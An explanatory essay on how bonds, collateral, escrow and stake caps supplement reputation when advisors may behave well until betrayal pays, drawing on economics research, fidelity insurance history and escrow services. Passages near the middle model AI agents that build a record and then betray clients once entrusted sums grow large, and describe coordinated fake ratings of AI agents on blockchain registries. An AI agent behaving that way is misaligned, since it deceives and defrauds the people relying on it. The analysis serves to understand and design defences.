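# Bonds, collateral, escrow and stake caps as substitutes for reputation

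## Why can a good record fail to secure trust?

People who need advice they cannot check, such as patients seeing a doctor or investors choosing a fund manager, usually rely on the advisor's record of past conduct. Suppose an accountant advises a family firm on leases, payroll and tax deadlines for ten years and gets it right every time. The firm then sells its warehouse for $1 million and asks him where to invest the money. He recommends a property company without mentioning that he owns it, and keeps half of what the firm invests. His earlier advice was good, and it was the reason the firm trusted him with the $1 million.

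In credibility-then-betrayal, an advisor behaves well until someone trusts it with enough to make betrayal worthwhile. People have long backed up a record with other safeguards. A bond is a sum the advisor forfeits for proven misconduct. Collateral is an asset the advisor pledges to the client, who may seize it if the advisor breaks a promise. In escrow, a third party holds the payment or goods until both sides have met agreed conditions. A stake cap limits what the client can lose in one transaction or in all transactions over a period. What each safeguard can add depends on where the record falls short.

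### The friend and the enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, formally models a person deciding whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. A dishonest advisor would make the same promises as an honest one, so an advisor can become credible only by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. A friend does this because he wants the client to do well. An enemy has a reason to do it too, as Salonen and Wiberg (1987) summarise the argument in *Reputation Pays*, because looking like a friend now gives him better opportunities later. The partnership lasts until the enemy exploits the client's trust. Sobel's theory therefore explains why long arrangements can run without binding contracts and when they break.

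Salonen and Wiberg illustrate the mechanism with a small numerical game adapted from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills the same post five times. A safe candidate always brings the board 0.5 per term. A second candidate brings it 1 in a term when he serves it well and 0 in a term when he follows his own agenda. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is a friend, who prefers to serve it well. If he is an enemy, he earns 2 per term for good service and 3 for following his agenda, and he can earn 1 outside the post. For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate, because a one-in-three chance of 1 is worth less than a certain 0.5.

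Over five terms, the board hires the doubtful candidate. If he is an enemy, he serves it faultlessly for three terms, is equally likely to serve or betray in the fourth, and betrays in the fifth if he still has the post. This plan earns him 10 on average. Betraying in the first term would earn him 7, made up of 3 in that term and 1 in each of the four terms he would then spend out of the post.

After three terms of perfect service, the board still believes there is a one-in-three chance that it hired a friend, because an enemy would have behaved identically. Good service in the fourth term raises that chance to one half, since half of all enemies would have betrayed the board by then. But at one half, the board expects 0.5 from the person it hired in the last term, exactly what the safe candidate would bring, so the good record gives it no reason to prefer him.

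The board still gains from the arrangement. It collects 1 instead of 0.5 in each of the first three terms, because an enemy serves well while he has something to wait for. Salonen and Wiberg point out that the board does better in ignorance than it would if it knew it had hired an enemy. But this result depends on all five terms being the same size. If every payoff in the last term is multiplied by a hundred, the same reasoning allows the board to hire the doubtful candidate for that term only once in 200 times. If it hired him any more often, every enemy would serve well in the fourth term too, and the board would be back at one chance in three. The family firm did not reason this way when it handed over the million. A client who does gets no help from the record on the decision that matters most.

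Large future stakes help keep an enemy honest in the present. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found this in a model with the roles reversed, where the person receiving the advice has doubtful motives. When enough of the total stakes still lie ahead, this biased receiver acts against their immediate interest to keep getting good information.

### What a hundred good results prove

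Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and with it one can say precisely how much a record proves. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a friend produces this result ÷ chance that an enemy produces it)

Suppose the odds that the accountant is a friend start at 1 to 2. On small matters, a friend gives sound advice, and so does an enemy who is biding his time. A good result is equally likely from either, so it multiplies the odds by 1. After a hundred good results, the odds are still 1 to 2.

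A clean record is informative only if friends and enemies behave differently, but it can then be strong evidence. If enemies gave in to temptation on one small matter in ten, a hundred clean results would multiply the odds that the accountant is a friend by about 38,000, making it almost certain. If they gave in on one in a hundred, the multiplier would be only 2.7, and the chance that the accountant is a friend would rise from 33 to 58 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how an enemy behaves when little is at stake, which the client does not know. Enemies also have more reason to keep a clean record when clients give it more weight.

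The ten years still show that the accountant knows tax law, because an incompetent man could not have faked competence for a decade. But a disloyal man can act loyally for that long, so the record is weaker evidence of loyalty.

Economists distinguish between hidden types and hidden actions. When the type is hidden, the client does not know whether the advisor is a friend or an enemy, skilled or unskilled. When the action is hidden, the client does not know what the advisor does, such as whether he looked at the alternatives before recommending the property company. A client who reads a record as a character reference is trying to uncover the type, and the arithmetic above shows how that fails. But a record can also influence the action, because even an enemy will behave if he has enough to lose, and a good name is something to lose. To rely on a record in this second way, the client needs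 to know only how the advisor's gains and losses compare, not what type he is.

### The no-betrayal condition

Let s be the stakes, and let g be the share of the stakes that a betrayer gains, net of the fee he gives up by not serving honestly. Betrayal then brings him g times s. Against this he has two things to lose. One is the continuation value V, what remaining trusted is worth to him in today's terms: the future fees from this client and from any others who would hear of the betrayal, marked down because later money is worth less than money now. The other is B, whatever sum he has agreed to forfeit. He loses them only if the betrayal comes to light and someone actually imposes the penalty, and p is the chance of that. Honesty pays when

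p(V + B) ≥ gs

or in words, when the expected loss from betraying is no smaller than the gain.

Suppose the accountant's good name is worth $200,000 to him, the chance that he is caught and penalised is 0.8, he can keep half of whatever he diverts, and he has posted no bond. His expected loss from cheating is then $160,000. On a lease worth $20,000 he could gain only $10,000 by cheating, so self-interest is enough to make him give honest advice. Cheating becomes profitable when the stakes exceed $320,000. Every decision in his ten-year record involved less than that, but the warehouse money was far more, and cheating would bring him $500,000.

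Each safeguard changes a different term in the condition. A record affects V. A bond or collateral raises B, and here $425,000 would be just enough. Escrow lowers g by keeping part of the money out of the betrayer's reach, and it would have to cut his share from a half to 16 per cent. A stake cap limits s, and here it would have to be $320,000 or less.

The condition assumes that the advisor cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. A friend with scruples will stay honest even when it fails, and someone with a grudge may betray even when it holds. For advice, p may well be lower than the 0.8 above. A buyer can tell when goods never arrive, but a client who loses money on an investment may simply have had bad luck. An advisor who can blame the market therefore faces a low p, however much he has at risk. Because p multiplies both the bond and the value of his good name, a low p weakens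 both.

V shrinks as the relationship nears its end, so an advisor about to retire has little left to protect. V also tends to rise along with the temptation to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) makes much the same comparison for AI agents that sell services online, setting the lost reputation, the cost of starting again and any financial penalty against the one-off gain. In the model, an agent with a better reputation and a longer history gets more business. A better record therefore gives the agent more future income to lose, but also puts more money within its reach today. If the sums that clients entrust at one time grow faster than the income the agent can expect from staying honest, a longer record makes betrayal more attractive.

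### How sellers behave before they leave

Good data on advisors who turn dishonest are scarce because their betrayals so often pass for mistakes. The data on online sellers are better. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used the histories of a panel of eBay sellers to study what happened around negative ratings. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing at 5 per cent to shrinking at 8 per cent. A good reputation on eBay was therefore worth money, as it must be if V is to restrain anyone. Further negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first had and had much less effect on sales.

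One possible explanation is that sellers take less care once their reputation is damaged because they have less to protect. The working-paper version of Cabral and Hortacsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* presents a model based on this idea, in which sellers make less effort after their first bad rating.

Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave the site, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The no-betrayal condition predicts this, since a seller who has decided to leave has a V close to zero. But the pattern doesn't prove that sellers cheat because they plan to leave, since the ratings would look the same if a seller fell ill or took on too many orders, collected complaints, and quit because of them. Both probably happen, but the published findings don't show in what proportions. The working paper's model also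 implies that sellers with bad records may come back under a new identity, and that some sellers find it worthwhile to build up good ratings as buyers before they sell anything.

### Cheap names

Coming back under a new identity does more harm to a record than any single betrayal, because V is the value of the old name minus the value of a new one. If a new name costs nothing and strangers treat a newcomer as well as someone with a long record, V is zero and the record does not restrain its owner.

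*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large community whose members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history attached to a name. When names are permanent, punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round is enough to keep everybody cooperating. When names are free, this punishment fails because a cheater can collect 2 and return in the next round under a new name with no record of cheating.

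Cooperation can survive, but established members treat newcomers badly some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a history of their own. This gives members a reason to keep an old name, since a new one would make them newcomers again. Friedman and Resnick give the examples of an eBay seller who ships at once to a known buyer but waits for a newcomer's cheque to clear, and traders of game cards who expect the person without a reputation to post his card first. Most newcomers have done nothing wrong, but Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with occasional mistakes or a few malicious members, no other rule does significantly better than this one. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, the loss comes to about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would yield.

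"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" considers several ways to let people trust newcomers. One is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats shuts out honest people with little money. Another is a bond, which requires a central authority to judge who has misbehaved. The paper favours a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks identities before issuing the pseudonyms, but a cryptographic technique prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. This restores the full value of a record without exposing anyone's real name. However, the scheme needs a person to check at the start, and an operator can run as many copies of a piece of software, and open as many accounts for it, as they like.

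### Ratings of AI agents

AI agents that hire and pay one another now have rating systems of this kind, and the early results are poor. In January 2026 the ERC-8004 standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain. It provides public registries in which anyone can list an AI agent and almost anyone can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026, and found more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 ratings.

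Anyone may rate an agent except its registered owner or operator, and an owner can get around this rule by opening another account. Reviewers do not have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. To find accounts under common control, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source. By that test, 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base appeared to belong to coordinated groups.

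A shared source of funds suggests common control but does not prove it, since two strangers can draw their first money from the same wallet. But the largest groups also behaved alike, going from agent to agent with the same scores and the same template of labels, which independent customers would be unlikely to do. Without the suspect ratings, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have no rating, compared with 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15.8 per cent on Ethereum.

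Manipulation is also cheap. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the limits on a single rating are so wide that they hardly matter. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if a client ignores such extreme entries and accepts nothing above 100, the median agent needs only one more perfect score to pass 90, the level that Xiong and colleagues took as a mark of trust. The transaction fee for submitting that score was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

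The accountant had to do ten years of honest work to earn his record, and his clients benefited from it. Buying a score is much easier for someone planning a betrayal, because it requires no good service. Anyone who loses a bought score can replace it for less than a cent on two of the three chains, so V is almost zero.

The standard's designers warn in its specification that unfiltered averages are open to this abuse, and they expected others to build better scoring on top. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer reputation systems the design relies on did not yet exist. They did not try to show that anyone had lost money through a false score, and the sums were small. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, though that was still 259 times the cost of shifting its rating. The markets have grown since. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of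 agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October, and points out that a reputation score by itself does not limit how much a client can lose by relying on it.

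## How do bonds and collateral work, and how large must they be?

A bond of $425,000 would have removed the accountant's reason to cheat over the warehouse money. Write G for everything he could gain by cheating, which is g times s. The no-betrayal condition then gives the smallest sufficient bond:

B = G/p − V

Suppose a bookkeeper could steal $10,000 and her employer would catch her one time in four. To deter her, the penalty has to be four times the gain, or $40,000, because she would pay it only if caught. She already stands to lose a job worth $20,000 to her, so a bond has to supply the other $20,000.

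The job's value here means how much more it is worth to her than her next best job. If she could start equally good work the next morning, she would lose nothing by being dismissed, whatever her salary, so she would have to post the full $40,000.

The required bond depends heavily on the chance of detection. If the employer caught half of all thefts, the job alone would keep her honest and she would need no bond. If it caught one in ten, the bond would have to be $80,000, and if it caught one in a hundred, $980,000. The formula also assumes that she keeps the stolen money even if she is caught. If the employer always recovered the money when it caught her, she would gain only from the three in four thefts that went undetected, and a $10,000 bond would be enough.

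### Pay and prices that work as bonds

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, worked out this logic for officials who might take bribes. A government can monitor its officials and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose more by being dismissed than they would gain from a bribe. But high pay is expensive, and it deters bribery less as officials approach retirement.

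Becker and Stigler proposed that each officer pay a fee on joining, about as large as the temptation he will face. He receives the interest on it as extra salary while he serves, and gets the fee back as a pension if he retires with a clean record, so he can still lose it on his last day. An honest officer ends up no worse off than in another job, and the government pays nothing extra over his career.

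Clients can create a similar incentive by paying a higher price. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied sellers whom no court would force to keep their promises. Such a seller performs if its price is far enough above its costs that it would lose more in future profits by cheating than it would gain. Suppose an advisor charges $2,000 a year more than the minimum he would accept for honest service. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $2,000 a year forever is worth $20,000 today. If he cheats and his clients find out, he loses that amount, just as he would lose a $20,000 bond.

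The price premium's one advantage over a deposit is that nobody has to hold the advisor's money. But the clients pay the premium every year and never get it back, and it deters only an advisor who expects many more years of business. Klein and Leffler's argument also explains why firms sink money into advertising and other assets that are useless to anyone else. A firm that cheats and loses its customers can't sell its old advertisements, so the spending gives customers some reason to think the firm plans to stay honest.

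### From relatives to guarantee companies

Most workers who handled other people's money had neither a large deposit nor a price premium to lose. Traditionally, a third party called a surety guaranteed the worker's honesty or competence to the employer, according to *Corporate Bonding*, an account of the surety business. The practice is ancient, and Penniman (1911), in *Manual of Fidelity Insurance and Corporate Suretyship*, quotes a complaint about it from the Book of Proverbs: "He that is surety for a stranger shall smart for it."

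People who stood surety for friends and relatives suffered too. Henry Rodgers, an official of the Bank of England, proposed a company that would take over their risk. According to The National Archives' *Records relating to the Guarantee Society*, he and George Palmer gathered data from the Bank, other bankers, and brewers, and the Guarantee Society opened for business in London in June 1840. It offered the first fidelity insurance, under which the company, instead of a wealthy relative, promised to repay employers if their postmasters, bank clerks, insurance agents or telegraph workers embezzled.

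In 1853 New York passed a law permitting such companies, but none did fidelity business under it until 1880. In 1881 the state allowed a company's guarantee to replace the usual security on legally required bonds. By 1911, Penniman reported, companies had almost entirely displaced personal sureties. The forms that banks used in the early 1900s developed into the crime insurance that businesses buy today, according to the American Bar Association's *History and Development of Mercantile Crime Policies*.

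A clerk who stole while his uncle stood surety was stealing from his uncle, so the uncle had good reason to watch him. An insurance company that took the uncle's place had no such personal hold over the clerk and had to investigate him instead. Penniman describes confidential inquiries into an applicant's associates, debts, habits and way of living. The company turned down applicants who spent more than their income allowed. It also wanted a good report from former employers, covering at least ten years if possible.

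That last requirement has the same weakness as a record, since a patient thief can also behave well for ten years. The questions about debts and spending are more useful against him because they bear on how badly he needs money now.

*Light Fingers and Visible Hands* (2021), a conference paper that uses the archives of British fidelity insurers from the 1840s onwards, reports that employees who stole rarely took as much as they could, and generally took what they needed. Bankers stole less often than people in other occupations, but took far more when they did. A bond large enough to cover the largest possible theft would therefore have been excessive for most clerks, though perhaps not for bankers. The paper also reports that a disproportionate number of employees charged with theft died by suicide after they were exposed. For some of them, disgrace evidently mattered far more than any sum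 an employer could have demanded.

### Who loses when the bond pays out

People use the word "bond" for both a deposit and an insurance policy. If the bookkeeper posts $20,000 of her own money, she loses it if her employer proves that she stole. Under a $20,000 fidelity bond, the insurer pays the employer, and the bookkeeper loses only what the insurer can recover from her. If she has $3,000 in savings, the policy can add at most $3,000 to her penalty. Her job and savings are together worth $23,000 to her, so a one-in-four chance of losing both costs her $5,750 on average. She therefore still gains on average by stealing $10,000, even though the employer is fully covered.

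An insurance policy can make an employer willing to trust a worker without making the worker more trustworthy. It deters dishonesty only through the insurer's claims against the worker, and otherwise improves honesty only when the insurer refuses to cover people it distrusts. Insurance may also weaken deterrence, because an employer who expects to be repaid has less reason to check the books. Similarly, a company's guarantee can make people willing to trust an AI advisor without making the advisor more trustworthy.

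Losses on bonds have sometimes surprised insurers. Lunt's *Surety Rate-Making* (1938) contrasts two kinds of bond. Some American states required estate agents to guarantee that they would not mislead their clients. With one notable exception, losses on these bonds had been light for years, though Lunt would have expected heavy losses because of how agents talk up a property. Merchants who borrowed against unpaid invoices guaranteed that the invoices were genuine and that they would hand over the customers' payments. These were mostly established, reputable firms, and they risked prison and permanent ruin if they cheated. Yet the losses were so bad that many surety companies stopped writing the bonds, despite charging extremely high premiums.

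Lunt doesn't say why the merchants cheated. One plausible reason is that a merchant close to bankruptcy is about to lose his good name anyway. The estate agents' good results may mean that they were more honest than people supposed, or that their clients found it hard to prove they had been misled. The second possibility is discouraging for anyone who wants to bond an advisor, because it would mean that the bonds seldom paid out even when the advice was dishonest.

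A guarantee also depends on the guarantor's solvency. Lunt describes a surety company whose failure produced about 35,000 claims. More than five years after the authorities took it over, the holders of about 70 per cent of the claims allowed by then had received nothing, and the rest had received 10 per cent.

### The Federal Bonding Program

Commercial insurers often refuse to cover the people who most need someone to vouch for them. In 1966 the US Department of Labor set up the Federal Bonding Program, which gives free fidelity bonds to employers who hire people with criminal records, people recovering from addiction and others they consider risky. The department's *Supporting Statement for Fidelity Bonding Issuance* gives the coverage as $5,000 to $25,000. Each bond covers the first six months of employment, and the employer bears no part of a covered loss.

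The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Bonding Program* reports that the programme has issued 70,000 bonds since it began, with a success rate of 99 per cent. According to the Oregon Employment Department's *Federal Bonding Program*, this means that only 1 per cent of bonded workers proved dishonest.

This is encouraging about the workers, but it is poor evidence that bonds deter theft. The worker posts nothing, so the bond gives him little new reason to behave. The count isn't compared with one for similar workers who had no bond, and it leaves out thefts that nobody discovered or claimed for. Six months is also a short test, because someone who meant to earn trust and then abuse it could wait until the seventh month, when the cover has ended and the employer may be giving him more responsibility.

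Few employers have used the programme. It served about 900 people a year until 2019, when the department awarded $2.2 million to 24 states to buy more bonds, according to a contract notice in SAM Daily (2022). According to the department's later supporting statement, it served 1,450 people with criminal records in the previous year. The contractor that runs the programme costs about $240,000 a year, or roughly $165 for each of those 1,450 people, excluding the price of the bonds.

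### Does insurance make employers willing to hire?

Low use of the insurance might mean that employers don't value it. In *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2022) tested this with a large American staffing platform, where businesses post short-term jobs and any worker who meets their criteria can accept. In March and April 2020 the platform emailed 7,450 hiring managers and asked whether they would let people with criminal records accept the jobs they posted. It told them truthfully that their answers could determine who could accept those jobs in future. The questions were completed by 1,095 managers from 913 businesses.

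The researchers randomly varied the wage subsidy. Some managers were offered none, while others could have between 5 and 100 per cent of the worker's pay covered. Each manager then considered insurance against theft and safety incidents, a requirement that the worker had already done well in one or more jobs on the platform, and a background check limited to recent years. The researchers also randomly varied the size of the insurance policy, the number of past jobs required and the number of years checked.

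| Terms offered | Share of businesses willing |
|---|---|
| No subsidy or other condition | 39% |
| Insurance of up to $5,000 | 51% |
| One earlier job done satisfactorily | 50% |
| No arrest or conviction in the past year | 60% |
| Platform pays the entire wage | 54% |

The smallest policies had about the same effect as a subsidy of 80 per cent of wages. Raising the cover to $100,000 or $5 million brought the increase to about 16 percentage points, but this was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of the small policies. Most managers who responded to insurance therefore seem to have worried about modest losses such as petty theft. Cullen and colleagues suggest that employers may make little use of the federal programme because they have never heard of it or find it hard to navigate.

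Managers valued one satisfactory job about as much as $5,000 of insurance. A patient thief would do one job well, or even five, before stealing, so a good record gives little protection against him, whereas insurance would still pay after the theft. But managers also want someone who turns up and works hard, and one good job is evidence of that.

Managers seem to exaggerate the risk of theft. Cullen and colleagues calculate that, at the platform's typical wage of $15 an hour, a business indifferent to risk would value the insurance as highly as the subsidy only if it expected a covered loss on 1.9 per cent of working days. Over six months, about nine workers in ten would cause a loss at that rate. The federal programme reports dishonesty in one bonded worker in a hundred. The two figures cover different workers and different losses, and some managers may simply dislike risk, but the gap is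 very large.

The experiment tested whether managers would hire, not whether insured workers behaved better. Only about 14 per cent of the managers contacted took part, and they came from businesses that used the platform heavily. Still, the results led the platform to offer insurance of up to $1 million, and by August 2021 more than 12,000 jobs had opened to people with criminal records.

### What collateral reveals about a borrower

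Unlike someone who posts a deposit, a borrower who pledges collateral can usually keep using it, as a homeowner does with a mortgaged house. Lenders ask for collateral not only to recover their money but also because a borrower who could lose a house has more reason to repay, the same incentive a bond provides. The borrower's willingness to pledge the house may also reveal something the lender can't observe.

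Bester (1985), in *Screening vs. Rationing in Credit Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed how lenders can sort borrowers by risk by offering them a choice of contracts. Suppose a bank offers $10,000 either at 20 per cent interest with no collateral, or at 5 per cent with $10,000 of collateral. A safe borrower has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting. Her average cost, counting the interest she pays if she succeeds and the collateral she loses if she defaults, is $690 for the secured loan and $1,960 for the unsecured one. For a risky borrower with a 15 per cent chance of defaulting, the secured loan costs $1,925 on average and the unsecured one $1,700. The safe borrower therefore chooses the secured loan and the risky borrower chooses the unsecured one, which lets the bank tell them apart.

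An honest advisor expects to get his bond back, so posting it costs him only the use of the money. An advisor who plans an early betrayal expects to lose the bond if the client catches him, and may prefer to find another victim. A bond can therefore separate friends from enemies at the start, before the advisor has a record to judge. It works less well against an enemy who plans to serve honestly for years, because the loss he expects is distant and he can collect fees in the meantime. To deter him, the bond must be large enough to satisfy the no-betrayal condition when he is tempted.

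Collateral can also sort borrowers badly. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, pointed out that people with a lot to pledge may have become rich by taking risks that paid off. If they still take such risks, a lender that demands more collateral may attract worse borrowers and lose cautious people of modest means.

*Borrowing Requirements, Credit Access, and Adverse Selection* (Jack, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) separated the sorting effect from the incentive in an experiment with a cooperative that lent Kenyan dairy farmers money for large water tanks. The cooperative usually required a high deposit and guarantors, and 2.4 per cent of farmers offered those terms took a loan. When it let the tank itself serve as collateral, the share rose to 41.9 per cent. It repossessed no tanks from farmers who still had to secure a quarter of the loan in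 other ways, and only 0.7 per cent of tanks from those who had to secure 4 per cent of it.

The cooperative also waived part of the requirement for some farmers after they had agreed to it. These farmers had accepted the stricter terms but now had less at stake, so any change in their repayment would show the effect of the incentive alone. The researchers found no sign that these farmers repaid less reliably, but they did find signs that very low requirements attracted worse borrowers. In this setting, the deposit affected who borrowed but did little to change how people behaved once they had the loan. However, every farmer on the new terms could still lose the tank, which may have been enough incentive to repay.

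### Why do employers watch workers instead of bonding them?

In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why bonds are so rare in employment when the formula suggests they should be common. In their model, a firm can discourage shirking or theft by watching its workers, by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, or by taking a bond. If the gain from shirking is 1, the wage is w and the worker could earn r elsewhere, the bond must be at least 1/p − (w − r). This is the same formula as before, with w − r as the value of keeping the job.

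Monitoring and high wages cost the firm money, while a bond that it returns costs it nothing. The cheapest policy in the model is therefore to pay the going wage, spend nothing on monitoring, and require a bond large enough to make up for the small chance of catching anyone.

In practice, firms rely heavily on monitoring. In 1983 about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Businesses were spending some $12 billion a year on security. Many firms checked every expense claim, although they could have checked a few and punished cheats severely. Theft still cost an estimated $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

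**Workers without savings.** Large bonds may be rare because most people can't afford them. Dickens and colleagues found this explanation inadequate because most workers have some savings, and a firm could take a small deposit or pay nothing for the first few weeks, yet few do either. The Kenyan results suggest that they dismissed the explanation too quickly, since easing the deposit and guarantor rules brought in many borrowers who went on to repay. A worker with no money today can still build up a bond from later earnings, as in Becker and Stigler's pension scheme, but the employer is exposed until the bond has grown. An insurer can cover that gap, but this removes most of the deterrence.

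**Employers who keep the money.** An employer who holds a bookkeeper's $20,000 bond can keep the money by falsely accusing the bookkeeper of misconduct. One solution is to send forfeited bonds to a third party, as baseball teams do when they give players' fines to charity. Dickens and colleagues replied that the employer could still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepted lower pay or worse conditions. They asked whether readers would trust them with $10,000 that they could only give to charity. It is safer to have an independent person decide whether misconduct took place, but that person needs a way to find out.

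Dickens and colleagues doubted that fear of dishonest employers was the main obstacle to bonds, because large firms pay more than small ones. If that fear were the main obstacle, workers would trust large, well-known firms with bigger bonds, and those firms could pay lower wages.

**Mistakes about guilt.** Even an honest judge sometimes punishes the innocent. If an honest worker has a chance f of losing her job and her bond by mistake, they deter her only to the extent that cheating makes the loss more likely. The smallest sufficient bond becomes

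B = G/(p − f) − V

With a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation, the bookkeeper's bond rises from $20,000 to $30,000. An honest bookkeeper would then lose $1,500 on average, besides risking her job, and would want higher pay. If an honest person were as likely to lose the bond as a cheat would be, no bond would work, however large.

Dickens and colleagues accepted that the risk of mistakes can justify some monitoring, but thought it explained little of what firms spend on monitoring. They argued that a firm with a test that catches a few cheats without accusing the innocent can use that test alone and demand a very large bond. This argument is reasonable for thefts such as a missing cash box, but much weaker for advice, because bad luck and betrayal can look alike there.

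English and American courts enforce a sum agreed in advance for breaking a contract only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. They treat anything much larger as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. In earlier centuries English creditors used penal bonds, under which the whole sum fell due however little harm the breach had done, but legislatures in both countries eventually prohibited them. When few thefts are detected, the formula often gives a bond much larger than the loss, such as the bookkeeper's $20,000 bond, which is twice what she could steal.

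Courts don't usually treat dismissal as a penalty, even when the worker loses far more than the employer did. This helps explain why employers rely on well-paid jobs that people fear losing. The rule against penalties also matters less for an advisor whose clients lose more than he gains, or whose betrayals usually come to light. The accountant's $425,000 bond, for example, would have been smaller than the $500,000 he took. Dickens and colleagues themselves noted a problem with the legal explanation. If the rule often constrained firms, courts would have heard many employment disputes about it, but they heard few. That may be because firms don't write clauses they know are unenforceable.

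**Resentment.** Dickens and colleagues suspected that morale was the most important practical limit on bonds. Asking honest workers for a bond implies that the firm expects them to steal. Many people do more than their job requires out of goodwill, and a firm that offends them may lose more than it saves on theft. Managers are also reluctant to impose a penalty that seems out of proportion to the offence, which makes a cheat less likely to pay it. The argument is plausible, but the paper has no measurements of how workers respond to bonds. Resentment is also likely to depend on custom, since a clerk in the 1840s had little reason to take offence at a guarantee that employers demanded of every clerk.

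With bonds limited in these ways, a firm has to pay employees more, monitor them more closely, or both. *Cleaning House* studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that introduced software to detect employee theft, and found that theft fell and productivity improved. In the bookkeeper's case, raising the chance of detection from a quarter to a half would deter theft as much as her entire $20,000 bond, without requiring her to have $20,000.

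Deposits are common where these difficulties are small. Dickens and colleagues give the example of shops that rent out bicycles, cars and video cassettes. A customer who damages a bicycle can rent from someone else next time, so the threat of refusing future business does little to deter damage. The shop can usually see the damage when the bicycle comes back, the deposit is affordable, and customers aren't insulted by being asked for one. Advice doesn't meet at least one of these conditions, because clients often can't tell whether it was good.

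## What does escrow protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A bond works only if the advisor has something to lose. Escrow can protect a client even when the advisor owns nothing, because the money at risk is the payment the client was going to make anyway.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200 for a second-hand camera from a seller in another city. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the money and send nothing. If the seller ships first, the buyer can keep the camera and never pay. *Hope or Hype* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2004) describes the seven steps an online escrow service uses to avoid both problems.

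The buyer and seller agree on a price (step 1), then agree to use the service and pay its fee (step 2). The buyer sends the $200 to the service (step 3), so he can't take the camera without paying. The service tells the seller that the money has arrived (step 4), and she ships the camera (step 5). She gains nothing by sending an empty box, because she gets no money until the buyer has looked inside. If the buyer is satisfied, he tells the service (step 6), and it pays the seller (step 7). If he isn't, he sends the camera back and the service refunds him.

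The buyer's one remaining way to cheat is to claim that a good camera is faulty. Having to return it removes most of the gain, though he could send back a broken one of the same model.

In Hu and colleagues' model, escrow makes honesty more profitable than cheating for traders who would otherwise cheat. In the no-betrayal condition, escrow brings g close to zero, so the seller needs neither a good reputation nor a bond. In *Incentive-Compatible Escrow Mechanisms*, Witkowski, Seuken and Parkes (2011) recommend escrow for sellers whom reputation can't restrain, such as those who are about to leave or can easily change their names.

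Escrow works only if the buyer can judge the goods before the escrow service releases the money, the service is honest, and someone can decide who is right when the buyer and seller disagree.

### Why do traders decline escrow?

Hu and colleagues cite a 2001 survey in which only 6 per cent of online auction buyers had paid through an escrow service. The price explains much of this. Escrow.com, the main provider, charged 3 per cent on items worth up to $5,000, or 6 per cent if the buyer used a credit card. Estimates of the fraud rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Even at the higher fraud rate, the buyer of the camera would pay $6 to avoid an average loss of 20 cents.

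In the model, no honest trader uses escrow once the fee, as a share of the price, reaches 2c/(1 + c), where c is the share of traders who would cheat. At a 3 per cent fee, nobody uses escrow unless more than about 1.5 per cent of traders would cheat. Hu and colleagues calculated that providers could have made more money by charging less than 2 per cent.

When the fee is this high, some honest sellers refuse escrow, as would-be cheats do, so a buyer can infer little from a refusal. A refusal would be more suspicious if escrow were cheap enough for every honest seller to accept.

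Escrow also competed with free guarantees. eBay's covered losses of up to $200, less a $25 charge, and its payment company PayPal covered up to $500. Buyers were less likely to pay for escrow when the seller had good ratings. This is reasonable if ratings are reliable, but it exposes buyers to a seller who builds up good ratings in order to disappear with a large payment.

### Alipay and Taobao

Chinese buyers faced a greater risk of fraud and got less help from the courts. When Alibaba opened its online marketplace Taobao in 2003, buyers and sellers wanted to trade but often couldn't agree on who should go first, the political economist Lizhi Liu explains in China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu*.

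Alibaba launched the escrow service Alipay in December 2004, 19 months after Taobao. According to TechNode (2014), Alipay held each payment until the buyer confirmed that the goods had arrived or until ten days after the seller shipped them. The deadline protected sellers from buyers who never confirmed. Parcels normally arrived within ten days, so most buyers had time to open the box, but not to find a fault that took a month to appear.

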